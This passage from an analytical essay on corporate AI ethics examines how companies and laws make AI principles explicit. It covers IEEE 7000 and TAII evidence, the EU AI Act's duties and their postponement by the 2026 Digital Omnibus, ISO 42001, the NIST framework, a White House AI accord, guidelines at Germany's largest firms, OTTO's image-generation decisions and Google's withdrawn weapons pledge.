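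- **Approve 55 fewer people in group A**, at a net cost of about $7,000 (51 good loans lost and 4 bad ones avoided).

A bank that counted only its own costs would refuse the 55 people in group A. The ratio would reach 0.80 and the team could close its register entry, but no more people in group B would get loans. If the bank thought the chance of a penalty was only 0.1%, the expected penalty would be $5,000, and it would save money by leaving the gap alone, even though the applicants' situation is the same in both cases.

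Choosing borderline applicants would lower the cost of the first option, but the problem would remain for any duty that nobody enforces. Clearly explaining a rejection takes staff time, and if the applicant never complains, there is no risk to weigh against that time.

IEEE 7000 also uses the language of risk, but its threats are to a value or a requirement, so a control can be necessary even if the company would lose nothing without it. Executives could use the stack in the same way by writing their theme as "applicants may lose access to credit because of the group they belong to". They would then need a reason other than cost to care about this. That reason could come from an AI principle or just as well from the ordinary business ethics that the frameworks are supposed to supplement.

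### Tests of the frameworks

Researchers do not seem to have published a trial testing whether AI systems treat people better at companies that use one of these frameworks than at similar companies that don't. The frameworks remain proposals, although some have more supporting evidence than others.

Of the proposed frameworks, IEEE 7000 has the most evidence behind it. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) tested the standard's three philosophical questions on plans for a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. The questions helped participants think of more values, including more varied and original ones, such as human contact. Participants also found possible social and ethical problems and ways to reduce them. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, in three case studies, the standard revealed ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development methods.

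These results support the part of the method that draws out values. They don't cover what happens when executives rank those values or when developers must meet the requirements under a deadline. A longer list of harms is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the 54 possible violations at the telemedicine start-up could easily overwhelm a small company. Spiekermann also helped create the standard and has an interest in its success.

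One manager who had used the method, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform, told Spiekermann that it brought an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would use it again. Such a large change is encouraging if the old way of working was bad, but it also shows how much the method requires. Companies may need a different system architecture, and they may have to drop suppliers who refuse to give access to their systems. Investors may not want to pay for these changes.

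IEEE states that it does not independently test the information in its standards or the soundness of the judgments in them. It relies on consensus among volunteers, which can show that many experts find a method reasonable, but a trial is needed to show that it works.

The Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Implementation (TAII) framework has attracted some interest but little visible use. Its online template shows 86 uses, though some of these may be people who only opened it to look. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development includes TAII in its catalogue of AI tools, but the entry lists no use cases. Futurium's *First Steps of Trustworthy AI Implementation by Using the TAII Framework Canvas* describes the framework as offering companies "a first orientation", and it is fairer to judge it by that modest aim.

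Two theoretical exercises apply TAII to real products. Polo Friz applied it to Tesla's humanoid robot, and Guerrero Peño (2022), in *How the TAII Framework Could Influence the Amazon’s Astro Home Robot Development*, to a home robot that Amazon had already released. Both were volunteers at SocialTechLab.eu, which Baker-Brunnbauer founded, and neither describes any involvement by the manufacturer. Their advice is mostly general. For example, Polo Friz recommends that Tesla choose its input data carefully but sets no test for that data. Both expect the framework to require extra money and staff.

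The other proposals have even less evidence to support them. Brendel and colleagues based EMMA on the literature and presented it mainly as a research agenda. Agbese and colleagues left the testing of tools for the stack to future work. The researchers who designed the canvas planned to test it in workshops and surveys after publishing it. The 12 executives supplied its requirements but did not use the finished canvas to make a decision.

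As a useful and fairly cheap first test, researchers could give the lending data to ten teams of managers, have each team fill in the same framework separately, and compare the requirements they wrote. If most teams noticed the gap in approval rates and could defend the measure they chose, the framework would merit a longer trial in a real bank. If half of them wrote a requirement that the existing model already met, the bank would know not to rely on the completed framework.

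## Laws, standards and company cases

Companies can ignore researchers' frameworks, but those that sell or use AI in the European Union increasingly have to put requirements in writing. The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, turns parts of the 2019 guidelines into duties backed by fines. Elsewhere, companies mostly face voluntary standards and commitments, though top managers who follow them are also expected to adopt policies and name the people responsible.

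### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in products such as lifts. The bank's lending model would be high-risk. Providers of chatbots and image generators mainly have to make clear that AI is involved, and few specific rules apply to most other systems.

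Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own lending model is both. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

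The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left the articles on risk management and human oversight unchanged.

Under those articles, a provider must manage a high-risk system's risks throughout the system's life by identifying known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, taking measures against them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Risks to people count even if they would cost the company nothing, which is an advantage over frameworks built on business risk.

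The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. This would help with the lending model, because the bank would have to choose a fairness measure before the test. But the Act doesn't specify whether to use equal approval rates or equal error rates, and a bank that already knows how its model performs could still pick the measure the model passes.

The provider has to design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The deployer has to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank could formally meet this requirement by naming a loan officer, but if she has 30 seconds for each application and her bonus depends on speed, she will rarely override the system.

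The documentation duties come closest to explicit representation. A provider must prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It must also have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions, including a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Banks can meet most of the quality management duty by following existing governance rules for financial firms, which suits the finance executives who built their AI frameworks on existing risk controls.

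The Act also addresses suppliers that don't know what their customers are building. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must tell the customer about the system's known limitations and failure modes. The 2026 amendment made breaches of these duties punishable by large fines. But the supplier of face-matching software could avoid much of this by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

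AI literacy is the broadest duty, because it applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. Since February 2025, the law had required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The amendment instead requires them to take measures that "support the development of" AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the European Union, strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and especially burdened smaller ones. The new duty is harder to check. It is also easier to meet, and a one-hour webinar might be enough even if staff learn little from it.

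### When the duties apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the page for the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply less than a week later. The table shows the dates as of December 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; AI literacy, with the softer wording since July 2026 |
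| 2 August 2026 | Notices for chatbots; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking by systems already on the market; bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU product law |

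*Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains the two dates for marking AI-generated content and warns companies to keep planning despite the delays.

The duties on risk management, human oversight and documentation are therefore law, but companies do not yet have to comply with them. The legislators explained that compliance had become harder than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Standards bodies, like companies, evidently need a long time to turn a general demand into something people can check.

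Older systems also get a long exemption. If the bank starts using its lending model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding systems that work, but gives them a reason to release a model early and then avoid changing its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

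### The seven EU requirements in the Act

*Recital 27*, part of the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, lists the seven EU requirements as "non-binding ethical principles", but many of the Act's duties address the same issues. The duties in the table apply to high-risk systems unless otherwise noted.

| EU requirement | Main legal duties | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design for oversight; trained people with authority | Oversight of most other systems |
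| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The same care for most other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality checks; the GDPR for personal data in any system | Quality checks on data for other systems |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers; notices and marking for chatbots and AI-generated content | Explaining how most other systems work |
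| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; discrimination law for any system | The measure of fairness; diverse teams; consulting those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights by some deployers, including banks | Nearly all environmental and wider social goals |
| Accountability | Written responsibilities, technical documentation and logs | Ethics committees; audits beyond what the law demands |

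Environmental well-being has the weakest legal support. The managers interviewed in 2021 took no environmental measures in developing AI, and the European Union's AI Act would give most of them little reason to do so. For systems that are not high-risk, the Act's *Recital 165* encourages companies to write codes of conduct and voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements.

Executives who equated AI ethics with data protection law would find some of these requirements familiar. A bank that has to assess its model's effect on fundamental rights may reuse relevant parts of its GDPR assessment. But the two assessments differ in scope, since a lending model can keep every applicant's data safe and still refuse too many good borrowers.

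The law also narrows the disagreement between the two honest executives over the bank's chatbot to whether it is obvious that customers are dealing with AI. Since August 2026, the provider has had to design such a system so that customers learn this, unless it is obvious.

### Standards for top management

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI across an organization, makes particular demands of top management, which has to:

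- adopt a written AI policy and objectives that fit the company's strategy
- build the requirements into ordinary business processes and provide the resources
- assign responsibilities and authority
- review at planned intervals whether the system of management still works

The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate, which makes the standard useful to a customer who can't inspect the supplier. The certificate mainly covers how the company manages AI. It doesn't prove that a particular lending model is fair, and it isn't enough by itself to show that the company complies with the AI Act.

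The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published in 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks, and the organization documents roles and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Only a quarter of the financial organizations in Kelley's study had a complete inventory. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept, so a bank could follow it carefully with a fairness threshold of 0.80, 0.90 or none at all.

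Neither document is legally binding on its own, so "require" means less here than in the AI Act. A company has to meet the ISO standard if it wants the certificate, and NIST's framework is a set of recommendations. Either can become binding through a contract, for example if a hospital buys software only from certified suppliers. While the contract lasts, a manager at the supplier may see little difference between a voluntary standard and a law.

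### The White House accord

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

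*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to dates for the work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring outside auditors and mentions January dates for control standards and board reviews.

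The order of these dates is a little awkward because the auditors may be in place before there are control standards to audit against. They could use the time to learn how each company works, and they might improve the standards. But a company could also favor standards that its existing controls meet.

All of these commitments are voluntary and have no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, an outside auditor is a stronger check than written principles. Much will depend on whether the auditors can see what they need and publish what they find, and a company that hires its auditor can usually replace it. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

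Of the rules described here, only the AI Act legally binds companies, and its obligations take effect in stages. The accord still supports the view that explicit representation is spreading, because its commitments are audits, board reviews and dates that outsiders can ask about. Outsiders can't yet ask about results because the first deadline has not passed.

### Public guidelines at Germany's largest companies

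A study of Germany's 40 largest listed companies by Obermann, Lupp and Wilkens gives an idea of what companies do when the law leaves the choice to them. It appeared in a special journal issue, *Responsible and Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Güldenberg, Wilkens and Stoneham (2026). The researchers searched websites, annual reports, codes and other sources, and found 95 documents on how the companies govern their own use of AI. They checked the AI guidelines against eight criteria, including explainability, accountability, human agency, workers' health and the prevention of job losses.

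| Type of self-regulation | Companies | What the researchers found | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-codified | 21 | No public AI guideline | Beiersdorf, RWE, Zalando |
| Symbolic-technical | 8 | Brief principles, mostly about technology | Airbus, BASF, Deutsche Bank |
| Comprehensive socio-technical | 11 | Detailed principles and ways to carry them out | Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Volkswagen |

The name "non-codified" is misleading because it suggests that these companies have no written rules, when the researchers only failed to find a guideline they could read. Six of the 21 companies mentioned internal guidelines. Beiersdorf, which makes skin care products, reported binding rules for all employees who use generative AI. The typology is therefore weak evidence that large companies manage AI without written rules.

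The study also shows that companies can put AI principles in a business code. Bayer put its principles in its code of conduct, and the researchers still class them as comprehensive. BASF, Daimler Truck and Henkel also used their codes, but in less detail. The content of the principles seems to matter more than whether they have a separate document.

Outsiders can examine and cite a company's written guidelines, but not its unwritten values. Obermann and colleagues showed, for instance, that Deutsche Telekom's guidelines addressed all eight criteria in depth, while SAP's addressed four. Continental names "AI owners" responsible for carrying out its guidelines, so an employee or journalist can ask who they are.

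Even so, the grading required judgment. Airbus touched on six criteria and SAP on four, but the researchers considered Airbus's treatment superficial and placed it in the group below SAP. SAP also had committees, panels and offices for different parts of the work.

Four companies (Airbus, Continental, Deutsche Bank and the reinsurer Munich Re) cited the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Somebody at each company evidently knew about them, unlike most of the managers interviewed in 2021, but that could have been an executive, a lawyer or a consultant who drafted the text.

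Obermann and colleagues conclude that most of the 40 companies neglect social challenges in particular when they introduce AI. Public documents, which the researchers acknowledge may be incomplete, can't support so strong a claim. RWE, an energy company without a public guideline, reported that it had an AI control framework and involved employee representatives. It may do more about AI's effects on its workers than a company with a well-written statement of principles.

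They also collected documents twice, in autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, and found no significant difference, although the AI Act had entered into force in between. This doesn't rule out an effect of the law, since companies had had only a few months to react, most duties were still far off, and preparations may not appear on a website.

### Grading a company's practice

A maturity model describes stages of development so that managers can judge where their company stands and what to improve. Heger and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model*. The same six researchers published an earlier version at Microsoft in 2023, in which a company can rate itself on 24 dimensions, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". They based that version on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 people who worked on AI or responsible AI.

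In the 2023 model, leadership and culture are a foundation alongside written policy. The model also covers how teams cooperate and how they find, measure and reduce risks, so it includes both explicit and implicit ethics. A bank with an excellent policy could still get a low rating if its data scientists think about fairness only in the week before release.

Such a rating would help a manager find weak points, and it would be hard to produce without a written description of good practice. But it measures the organization, not what happens to loan applicants. People inside the company also have to choose the level, and they may be generous if their bonus depends on it. An outsider could check the rating against documents and interviews, though that would be slower and more expensive.

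### Weighing each use at OTTO

In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence as Continuous Proportionalization*, Sturm, Krause and van Giffen (2026) are less confident that a company can specify responsibility in advance. They place Heger and colleagues' model among approaches that treat responsible AI as a property to assess against set criteria. Other researchers treat it as a process of interpretation and negotiation, and Sturm and colleagues try to combine the two views. They illustrate their approach with OTTO, Germany's largest e-commerce company, which uses AI to make fashion images.

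Their approach borrows from a test that Prussian courts developed for judging state action. Applied to AI, the test has four questions:

1. **Legitimacy:** Is the aim acceptable?
2. **Suitability:** Can AI achieve it?
3. **Necessity:** Is AI needed, given the alternatives?
4. **Proportionality:** Do the benefits justify the drawbacks?

The researchers interviewed four people who led or managed work on AI images, observed three workshops and read internal documents. OTTO considered it legitimate to seek attractive images quickly and cheaply, as long as they followed its existing guidelines, which would rule out offensive or discriminatory images. Experiments then showed that AI was good at producing inspiring pictures but bad at reproducing a garment exactly.

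OTTO therefore treated the two main kinds of image differently. For marketing images, which only have to create interest, it set up a fully digital process that cost about 60% less than conventional production. For product images, which customers rely on when choosing what to buy, it used AI alongside photographs or computer simulations. Employees checked and corrected the images made from product photographs to keep them from misleading anyone. A general principle of honesty would support this distinction, but applying it also required finding out where the technology failed.

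OTTO compared possible uses by scoring them on more than 20 weighted criteria, including business benefits, strategic fit and risks. In one workshop, the scale for business value did not distinguish between the fashion projects, so the participants changed it. That was sensible if the scale was too coarse, but a team that wanted a favorite project to win would do the same. A record of the reasons for the change would help an auditor tell which had happened.

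Baby clothes were a harder case for OTTO, which had not photographed babies before and so had no established practice to follow. Its guidelines limited how much skin an image could show, but employees also worried that others might misuse artificial pictures of babies. One interviewee said that the company should proceed, but "not everything at all costs". Employees had not reached agreement by the time of the study. The virtue-ethics objection to written rules partly applies here, because the rule on skin did not settle whether to make the pictures at all, although it did set a limit while people were still deciding.

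OTTO thus combined fixed rules with case-by-case judgment, but it is less clear whether that judgment was mainly ethical. In law, an action is "necessary" if no less harmful means would achieve the aim, but OTTO largely asked whether AI was more efficient than photography or could make images that would otherwise not exist. Its test of proportionality drew on the company's maxim to "do the things that take us furthest forward". Photographers or models who lost work as a result might have judged proportionality differently.

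Sturm and colleagues also chose the four questions themselves and sorted the interview material under them. The case makes their account plausible, but it doesn't show that OTTO's staff thought in those terms. The researchers did not measure whether the process led to better results.

One example from OTTO supports the case for law. The company had thought hard about responsible AI but had not concluded that it should label its AI-generated images. At the time of the study, the images were not visibly marked, and an interviewee said that customers could not tell them from photographs of real models. The researchers expected the AI Act to change this.

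### Google's pledge on weapons

A company can also change its written principles when its interests or views change. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Google published seven objectives for its AI and four kinds of application it would not pursue. The four included weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

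In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the whole list of applications it had pledged not to pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the revision in a company blog post. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google still promises human oversight and refers to international law and human rights.

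Because Google's pledge was in writing, everyone could see when the company dropped it. If Google's leaders had merely been reluctant to make weapons, they could have changed their minds without anyone noticing. Withdrawing a pledge openly is also more honest than keeping it on a website and ignoring it. Critics can still reasonably see the withdrawal as proof that such pledges are worth little, since Google dropped this one when it became inconvenient.

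The revision replaced a fairly specific prohibition with general standards, which are harder to use against the company. Under the old list, an employee could object that a targeting system's main purpose was to injure people. Now the employee would have to argue that the system conflicts with human rights or lacks proper oversight, and a manager could more easily dispute that.

Lawmakers can also change rules, as they did when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and softened its AI literacy duty. But they had to publish a proposal, consult other bodies and get approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Google could change its principles without anyone else's approval. A company that wants its principles to last could require a board vote, a notice period and published reasons for any change, although the board could abolish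 those requirements too.

### Executives behind the documents

These cases show little about what executives in general rely on. Several people, including lawyers and communications staff, usually work on a large company's guideline, and executives may approve it for reasons largely unrelated to its content, such as satisfying investors, preparing for a law or matching a competitor.

A published guideline may be only weak evidence that a company's executives care about AI principles. Suppose the executives at half of all companies care about them. If 80% of those companies publish a guideline, and 60% of the others do too, then 70 of every 100 companies will have one, and the executives will care at 40 of those 70. Finding a guideline would therefore raise the estimate that a company's executives care only from 50% to 57%. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar whenever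 indifferent executives have almost as much reason to publish as committed ones.

OTTO offers a better view of how people reason, because the researchers heard them discuss real projects. But the four interviewees worked in content production and product management, and the researchers chose OTTO partly because it presents itself as a responsible user of AI. The most relevant remark by an executive comes from a talk that OTTO posted online in 2021, in which the chief information officer said that the company was "very much determined by the values of our owner family", who had given it a code of ethics with a section on the responsible use of technology.

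That fits the claim that executives start from general business ethics better than most company evidence does. But OTTO had written its values down, which fits poorly with the idea that companies usually leave theirs implicit. The evidence is also one executive's public statement, which doesn't show what this person would do if an ethical AI project lost money.

The explanation for Google's revision has the same limits. It shows that senior executives discussed AI principles in public and gave national security arguments for changing them. We can't tell from it how much competition or the prospect of military contracts influenced the decision, or whether colleagues objected.

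Internal records would be more useful, and the AI Act may produce some. From December 2027, providers of new high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit will have to document the risks they found and the measures they took. Regulators will be able to demand these documents, but researchers may not be able to. If a regulator shared anonymous copies, researchers could see how companies responded to the risks they recorded. Researchers would still have to interview executives about their reasons, ideally soon after the decision and before anyone had prepared a public explanation.
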